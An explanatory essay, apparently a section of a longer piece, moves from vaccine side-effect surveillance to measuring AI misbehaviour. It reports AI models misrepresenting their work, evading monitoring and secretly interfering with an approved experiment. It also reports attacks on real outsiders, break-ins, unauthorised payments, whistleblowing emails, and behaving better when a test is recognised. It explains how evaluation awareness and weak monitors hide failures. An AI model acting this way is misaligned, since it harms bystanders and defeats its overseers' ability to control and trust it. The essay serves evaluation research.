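Finding risks this small takes a very large set of records, and the records need checking. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, by Yih, Lieu and colleagues, used data from three health plans, supplied by the FDA's Mini-Sentinel programme and covering 2004 to mid-2011. The researchers found possible cases through billing and diagnosis codes, then read the medical records to confirm them, since a code may record only a suspicion.

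### From a rate to a decision

Regulators' mildest response to these rates is to change the label. European labels call a side effect common if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, rare if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and very rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. RotaShield's risk was near the boundary between rare and very rare, and its successors' risk is in the very rare range. If the only evidence is spontaneous reports, the label usually gives the frequency as "not known".

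Regulators can also restrict who gets the medicine. The FDA changed the Rotarix label in September 2010 after new data from Mexico. From October 2011, CDC's *Rotavirus ACIP Vaccine Recommendations* advised against vaccinating infants with a history of intussusception. US infants must also start the series before they are 15 weeks old, because the trials provided too little evidence about a later first dose.

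RotaShield left the market in October 1999, a decision that rates alone do not explain. With about four million US births a year, one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants would mean 400 to 800 a year. Rotavirus was sending more than 50,000 US children to hospital each year, and according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the vaccine had prevented almost all such admissions in trials. Keeping it would therefore have meant fewer hospital stays. But CDC's advisers considered intussusception a serious harm to healthy infants. Rotavirus was killing only 20 to 40 US children a year, and doctors believed that fluids by mouth could prevent most of its severe complications.

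The decision whether to vaccinate was easier with the newer vaccines. A 2006 analysis estimated that giving RotaTeq to the children born in one year would prevent 44,000 hospital stays and 13 deaths by age five. If the vaccine caused 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 children, the same group would have 40 to 240 extra cases.

In poor countries, the case for RotaShield would have been much stronger. Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children a year worldwide, or roughly one in 220 of those born. If the vaccine prevented only half of these deaths and caused intussusception in 1 in 10,000 children, it would have saved more than 20 children for every case it caused. CDC's advisers noted that the balance could differ elsewhere, but no other country had yet added RotaShield to its national programme, and its successor took another seven years to arrive. The estimate doesn't account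 for how well the vaccine would have worked in poor communities, where oral vaccines often do worse, as the cholera trial in Jakarta showed. But even if the estimate is much too high, the vaccine would still have prevented more deaths than it caused cases of intussusception.

### Surveillance in 2026

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for these reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. It replaces the older database for drug reports and also displays reports from VAERS. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outsiders can spot a cluster sooner. They still can't calculate a rate, because the platform doesn't record how many people took each product.

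Rare harms continue to turn up after approval. For example, the FDA has warned of a rare eye condition linked to GLP-1 drugs, which are widely used for diabetes and weight loss (RAPS, *Senate HELP to vote on Overton, FDA shelves CNPV, and more*).

On October 8, 2026, the US health department announced a broader plan for vaccines that includes an updated monitoring system, a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). In a CIDRAP op-ed, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott argues that the updated system will make the evidence worse.

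The payments could reduce under-reporting, which was why most of the RotaShield cases were missed at first. But they would also raise the number of reports even if the vaccines stayed the same, much as the news did in 1999, so analysts could not compare the new counts with those of earlier years. The proportional reporting ratio would be less affected if doctors reported every kind of side effect more often. If doctors mainly added reports of harms they had heard about in the news, the ratio would also rise for those harms, and only studies with a known number of vaccinated people could show whether the risk had changed.

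## AI models: failures under test and failures in use

A company that runs a chatbot can record its conversations and count uses as well as failures, whereas side-effect reports give a drug regulator only the failures. But the company has no conversations to count for a new model until it releases it. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the kinds of evidence OpenAI collects about its models, including fixed sets of test questions, simulated deployment, adversarial audits, which are stress tests, and monitoring of real use, which gives a base rate.

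*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives base rates for coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software for a user. In 8,600 real sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success about 2% of the time, and seriously evaded monitoring about as often. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's organization, Transluce, so the rates may differ for other users.

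### Searching for failures

An elicited failure is an AI misbehavior found by searching for inputs or settings that produce it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) devised simulated workplaces in which an agent could do harm. They ran these scenarios with Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one AI model plays the people and software around the model under test, and repeatedly refined them after reading the transcripts. To estimate how often a failure recurred, they ran a fixed scenario 20 times on each model and had another AI model classify the outcomes.

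In one scenario, an agent at an AI lab objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. The table shows how often seven of the 12 models interfered with the experiment without permission.

| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered but told the team | Total, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 10 | 11 |
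| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the models. Twenty runs are too few: the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is 22% to 61%, and a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so up to 14% of the time in the same scenario. They also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that they did not find the version that would make it fail.

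More runs would narrow the intervals, but the rates would still depend on how the team searched for scenarios. Suppose two models each fail badly in ten of 10,000 scenarios, but not the same ten. If a team adjusts a scenario until the first model fails, it will find one of that model's ten. In that scenario, the first model will fail almost every time and the second hardly ever, although they are equally reliable overall.

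Picking the version with the worst result also exaggerates its failure rate. If a model fails 20% of the time in each of 50 versions of a scenario, and a team runs each version 20 times, the model will typically fail eight times, or 40%, in the worst-looking version. New runs of that version would give a rate of about 20%, but they would not show how often real users create such a situation.

Demonstrations like these can still be good evidence of danger. A widely used model will be used in billions of situations, so a scenario can matter even if it never recurs exactly, as long as similar ones are common enough. A demonstration can also reveal a gap in a model's training. If a model trained to be honest deceives people in one strange scenario, the same gap may matter elsewhere, or in a more capable successor. Both arguments get weaker as the scenario gets stranger, because fewer real situations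 resemble it and the model may be acting in a way it never would in normal use.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes emailed the media and the FBI while writing audit logs of a company's internal documents. Its unusual instructions gave it a separate tool with full internet access and told it to decide for itself how to use its tools. It stopped sending these emails when it had more ordinary tools and instructions. The heavy hints in the original setup do not fully explain the emails, because the model almost never acted on similar hints that it could start a paperclip production line. The emails are therefore weak evidence about the model's training and even weaker evidence about how often it would report a real company.

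### Simulating a release

OpenAI has tried to forecast base rates before a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks through the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, which the team can add to its list.
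4. AI graders with fixed instructions check each reply for every misbehavior on the list. The share of replies that show a misbehavior is the forecast of its rate.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates with the forecasts.

This is a form of operational testing, since the sample comes from ordinary use. A situation that comes up in one conversation in 1,000 also makes up about one in 1,000 of the sample, so evaluators don't have to estimate its exposure separately. However, the sample reflects how people used the previous model, and they may use a new one differently.

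Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to part of the models' use. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

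The study compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the adversarially selected prompts were little use for predicting which failures would become more common. The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content. Across all categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

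The assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was more accurate.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation beat the challenging prompts | Simulation beat "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 2 of 5 categories | 3 of 9 categories |
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

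Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis, before looking at the results, that the simulation would be more accurate than a forecast of "no change". The average score across all categories did not support it, which is a real failure. However, the simulation did better where the rates moved, and a developer can never learn from a "no change" forecast that a misbehavior is about to become more common. The simulation's forecasts also correlate strongly with the real rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because some misbehaviors are always far more common than others, and a "no change" forecast would capture that too.

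The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The model and its users were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the technical setup, which caused most of the largest errors. If the setup had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it believes was the main problem.

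The same graders produce the forecast and the observed rate, so the check after release can't reveal misbehavior that they overlook. That misbehavior is missing from both figures, which can therefore agree and both be too low. Proof tests of safety valves have the same weakness.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they open files and send requests. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of its staff's coding agents. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would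 produce.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehavior rates with those in real use.

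In 95% of cases, the rate forecast from WildChat was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Even a forecast this rough can separate common failures from rare ones, because the real rates span four orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues put the average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations.

In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains mostly short chats from before agents were common, and about 3% of the sampled conversations are only a greeting.

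Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. They compared their ranking with published results from Petri, the tool that Lynch and colleagues used. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary and high-stakes failures may come from the same underlying tendencies, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as going along with bad requests. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes behavior.

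This result doesn't contradict the warning from Lynch and colleagues, because an overall score combines many scenarios, not just one that a team has refined against particular models. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how often each model fails. The judge in the WildChat ranking was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, although an older OpenAI judge produced almost the same order.

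### Forecasting failures too rare to see

By the 3/n rule, a simulation of 100,000 conversations with no failures can only rule out failure rates above 3 per 100,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating the chance that it produces the bad behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. One way is to run the query many times and count the failures. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts is more worrying than one that fails once in a billion, but a single run would probably not distinguish them.

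The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above a given level, then

ln S = a × score + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The forecast score of the riskiest query among n is

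−(ln n + b) / a

Here is an invented example:

| Riskiest query among | Chance that it produces the behavior | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The combined risk of many queries can be high even when each query's risk is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

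Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to believe that a model is safe to release.

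Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact piece of text, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They caution that such answers might not reflect the model's behavior elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) go further in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, arguing that answers about a described scenario are unlikely to represent what an agent does. An agent has to pick out the important facts from large numbers of emails and files, can take many actions that no questionnaire offers, and sees the results as it works.

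The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test contains the same kinds of prompt as real use. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that reliably makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts in real use would contain about ten. If the test contained none, the line would describe only the other prompts, and the forecast would be too low.

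In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found errors in this direction on real prompts. They used WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose retraining the model so that its riskiest responses fall closer to the line. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk.

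*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It estimated risk from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, and the estimates closely matched the risk on the other 70%. But this test was easier, because the unseen part was only 2.3 times as large as the part used for the forecast, and the whole set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. Jones and colleagues studied larger deployments, but only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day.

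Testers can also include more risky conversations than occur in real use, then correct for the excess. In the first section's example, a condition that arises in one use in 100,000 causes a failure 40% of the time. A tester could make that condition half of the sample, observe many failures, and then use the condition's real frequency to scale the result down to 4 failures per million uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites several recent attempts to estimate rare failures, and Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of sampling to deployment simulation. The method requires knowing which situations are risky and how often they arise. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

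### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and similar cues made most of the traditional tests easy to spot. The model labeled transcripts from simulated deployment as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

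Awareness distorts a measured failure rate only if it changes what the model does:

measured rate = (share of runs with awareness × failure rate when aware) + (share without × failure rate when unaware)

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time normally but only 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested, and it believes this in 60% of test runs and 5% of real ones. The measured failure rate will be 4.6% in the test and 9.6% in real use. If believing it is being tested instead raises the model's failure rate to 30%, perhaps because it treats the task as a game, the rates will be 22% in the test and 11% in real use. Tests can therefore understate or overstate the real failure rate, and the real rate is itself affected if the model sometimes mistakes real use for a test.

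*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them in the opposite direction.

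*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, which could explain the large effect on Fable 5.2. According to peralice, the work is very tentative, but if the result holds up, a model that knows what a test measures can look safer than it is, much like a bank that learns a stress test in advance.

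Developers do not always report how much evaluation awareness affects their results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so readers cannot correct the audit's results.

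Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the lab scenario. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, relies heavily on this reasoning, but its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models this way are weakening.

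### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, it described them as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) restarted the task from just before the attack, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

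Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how eight models would behave in similar situations. They counted how often each model tried to attack an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
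| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These results come from a stress test. The team designed the challenges around a known failure, and each one began with a record of failed attempts to solve it. Still, the incident was not a one-off, since six of the eight models tried to attack at least occasionally.

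Almost every row is hard to interpret because the models may have suspected that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra might attack less often if it believed that the targets were real, so its 32% could be too high. The rates for the newer Anthropic models could instead be too low, because these models suspected a test of their behavior much more often than Mythos 5, whose reasoning mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. The fall from 60% to 1% or less could therefore reflect better behavior or better recognition of the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. When asked afterwards, Mythos 5 correctly identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases, so even the 2% understates its ability to recognize the test.

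Practical obstacles are another possible explanation for GPT-5.5's zero. The model mostly cited them when it stopped short of an attack, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It might attack in a setting where attacking was easier.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing misbehavior in which the model wrote that nothing was real, because Mythos 5 wrote the same about real people in July. Its reasons were often invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the target was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

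## Practices AI evaluation could borrow

Anthropic (2024) compared AI safety tests to inspections of nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. AI evaluation could borrow more specific practices from banks, engineers and drug regulators, and AI developers have already tried parts of several.

### Separate numbers for separate decisions

Banks' capital depends partly on the losses projected in stress tests, while pricing and provisions cover average losses. An AI developer could likewise publish two figures for each kind of misbehavior, the stress-test result and the rate in ordinary use, and state in advance how it will use each. It might use the first to decide whether a model may act without a person approving each step, and the second to decide how many people review the model's sessions.

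Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has both a stress-test failure rate and an observed one, but the two aren't directly comparable. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's safety documentation, it acted destructively in 18% to 25% of coding tests in which testers had written the start of the session. In monitoring, Anthropic found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. These figures count different behaviors and use different units, whereas a bank's stress-test and observed loss rates are both shares of its loans.

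Williams and colleagues suggest publishing forecasts of misbehavior rates in each new model's safety report and later comparing them with the actual rates. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would appear in more than about 3 per 100,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, and their audit found none above that rate. This was a study hypothesis, but a release rule could set the same kind of limit.

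The comparison with banks fails in one important way, because an AI developer has no reserve like capital, which absorbs a loss whatever caused it. The developer can respond to a bad stress result only by retraining the model, restricting it or monitoring it more closely.

### How far a test goes beyond real use

A QT study reports how far the drug concentration produced by its high dose exceeds the highest concentration expected in patients. An AI developer could report how far a test exceeds the highest level expected in use for stresses that can be measured numerically, such as session length or the number of agents working together.

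Anthropic's hacking tests show why this would help. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and put the runs at 10 to 34 hours of active work. It is now adapting its audits to include sessions of thousands of turns. If a developer's longest audit has 200 turns and its longest real session has 5,000 (invented figures), the audit is only 4% as long as that session, and the developer should report this.

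Other stresses have no unit. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking task, and its results can be set beside those of the 100 simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues built after AISI's own incident:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to attack an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
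| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The two teams counted different things. Anthropic included faking an identity and deceiving a person, and its automated auditor tried to provoke failures. Still, the rates for the newer models differ by factors of about 30 and 100, and no measure comparable to a drug's dose shows how much harsher one test was than the other. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its test, such as an impossible task, arise in real use.

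The effect of stress also doesn't always grow steadily. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop. A test at one level of evidence would therefore not have reliably predicted the model's behavior at the next.

A harsher scenario may also be easier to recognize as a test. In UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, models could not reliably tell ordinary coding tasks in a simulated workplace from real ones, but they could pick out the alignment tests when asked.

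### Planting known failures

A QT study includes moxifloxacin to show that the study can detect a small effect. The AI equivalent is to train a model to have a known failure and check whether an audit finds it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise, in which teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what objective it had learned.

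In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who also reviews Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results and classified every model correctly.

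The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report. The planted failures thus showed which step of the audit needed fixing.

Three saboteur models are too few to measure test coverage, the share of failures that a test can detect. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. Anthropic reported that an auditing agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors in another exercise, so the 95% interval for its coverage runs from 35% to 93%.

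A larger exercise could lead to a bound on what an audit has missed. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer plants one failure in each of 20 copies of a model, and the audit finds 18 of them. Its estimated coverage is 90%, with a 95% lower bound of about 72%. The developer then audits the model it wants to release and finds nothing. If that model has k failures, and the audit has the same independent chance of catching each one, then

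chance of missing all k = (1 − coverage)ᵏ

The audit can rule out any number of failures for which this chance is below 5%:

| Coverage | Chance of missing one failure | Chance of missing two | Chance of missing three | Most failures that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, the estimate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 72%, the lower bound | 28% | 8% | 2% | 2 |
| 40%, if real failures are harder to find | 60% | 36% | 22% | 5 |

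Using the lower bound, the developer can say with about 90% confidence that at most two failures of this kind remain. The figure is lower than 95% because the coverage bound and the final step could each be wrong.

The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody can measure by how much. The saboteurs in the experiment had not learned to hide and sometimes stated their goal in their reasoning. If a model behaved well whenever it recognized an audit, coverage could be far below the measured figure. Testers also can't plant failures that nobody has thought of.

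When a test finds no failures, the result is easier to interpret if the test has also been run on failures planted deliberately. UK AISI found no sabotage when it had three Claude models do simulated research at an AI lab, but it cautions that a sophisticated model might sabotage the work only when confident of success. The result would be stronger evidence if the same tests had caught models trained to wait until they were confident of success.

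### Pairing test results with field results

The typhoid vaccine's efficacy was 55% in the challenge trial and about 80% in the field. With enough pairs like this, researchers could learn how to convert one figure into the other.

Williams and colleagues tried to do this for OpenAI's challenging prompts. For each kind of misbehavior, they fitted a line to the results of earlier GPT-5 models:

log(real rate) = a + b × log(test rate)

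Deployment simulation beat the line's forecasts for GPT-5.4 in six of nine categories. This is only weak evidence against calibrating stress tests, because each line relied on just a few earlier models.

The real rate also changes over time. In the typical category, it varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during that time, which may explain part of the variation. A published pair should therefore include the dates of the field data.

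Psychologists have a similar requirement for questionnaires. An extraversion questionnaire is useful only if people who score high also behave in a more extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that many AI safety tests have not met this standard. They concede that whether a model's answers predict its behavior as an agent is still an open empirical question, and paired results could help settle it.

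A developer would have to publish the cases where its evaluations failed to predict misbehavior as well as those where they succeeded. Anthropic published one such failure when it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misbehavior as severe as that in the hacking incidents. It had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope.

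The field data also need to include failures that the test doesn't list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using an AI model to find them from users' responses. Finding these failures is harder than counting typhoid cases, for which doctors have a blood test. It also depends on private conversations, so outsiders can usually check only the test results.

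### Expert estimates that data can change

Banks combined experts' estimates of operational losses with their own records. AI developers also rely on expert judgment about failures they have not seen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. It rates that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews of the report, one internal and one by METR, an independent AI evaluator.

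A phrase like that is hard to update. Suppose instead that experts expect a certain failure once in 10 million agent sessions, and that their opinion counts for as much as 20 million sessions of data (invented figures). This is equivalent to starting with two failures in 20 million sessions. If the developer then records three failures in 100 million real sessions, the new estimate is

(2 + 3) / (20 million + 100 million) = 1 in 24 million

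If the monitoring catches only half of the planted failures, the developer should count the 100 million sessions as 50 million. The estimate then becomes 5 in 70 million, or 1 in 14 million. Without this correction, poor monitoring would make the model look safer, just as a weak proof test does for a valve.

As in banking, the experts often work for the company that benefits from a low estimate of the failure rate, and there may be no data on the worst failures to correct their estimates. A model that sabotages work without getting caught adds sessions but no failures to the record, so the estimated failure rate falls when it should rise.

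### Incidents and the number of uses

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by October 16, 2026. In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online.

Nineteen cases would be about 1 in 1,000 if OpenAI had searched 20,000 runs, and about 1 in 100 million if it had searched two billion. Most of the cases date from May or June. The models of those months may have misbehaved more often, or OpenAI may have run them more or searched those months more thoroughly. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need the number of runs searched from each month. They would also need to know what the runs were for. The six cases OpenAI published on September 16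 all occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so they don't count failures with customers.

One case in Anthropic's October 9 report would be unusually easy to turn into a failure rate. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). Because the pages were selected at random, dividing the number of unwanted submissions by the number of pages visited would estimate how often this task goes wrong, but that requires both counts, not just a description of the case.

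Anthropic did give the number of runs for its hacking incidents, first for a search of hacking tests and then for a much wider one:

| What Anthropic searched | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The two rates differ almost 3,000-fold, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no similar opportunity. Neither rate measures how often Claude attacks outsiders when a hacking exercise accidentally gives it access to them. Calculating that would require the number of runs with the faulty configuration. All seven break-ins also came from exercises built by the same partner.

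The wider search also shows that known failures are useful for checking a search. The first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The wider one found all four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring evidence that it did not miss failures resembling those four.

A rate also depends on what counts as one incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the edits because they were similar to cases it had already shared. The edits could count as one incident or thousands, and leaving out similar cases makes a rate impossible to calculate. OpenAI said it was past time to define standards for sharing incidents.

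Companies also miss cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers called the Nightingale collective had found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI acted without permission. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that excludes elicited failures and grades the rest by severity, could be missing much worse incidents that companies overlooked or kept private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, but no US law required such disclosure as of September, according to Fortune (2026).

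Better monitoring will probably raise the number of reported cases. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so it may report more cases even if its models improve, much as reports about RotaShield surged after vaccinations stopped. Evaluators should count automatic flags separately from confirmed cases, because flags can be wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that a flag does not prove an agent disobeyed its instructions, and that the monitoring can miss real problems.

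### Changing models, attackers and shared failures

Even if every developer published its figures, AI evaluation would still lack an agreed unit of exposure. Crash rates can be given per mile and side-effect rates per patient, but an AI session can be anything from a single greeting to 34 hours of hacking. Developers could report several units, such as sessions, hours and actions, and treat chatbots and agents separately. This is the easiest of these obstacles to remove because it mostly requires agreement.

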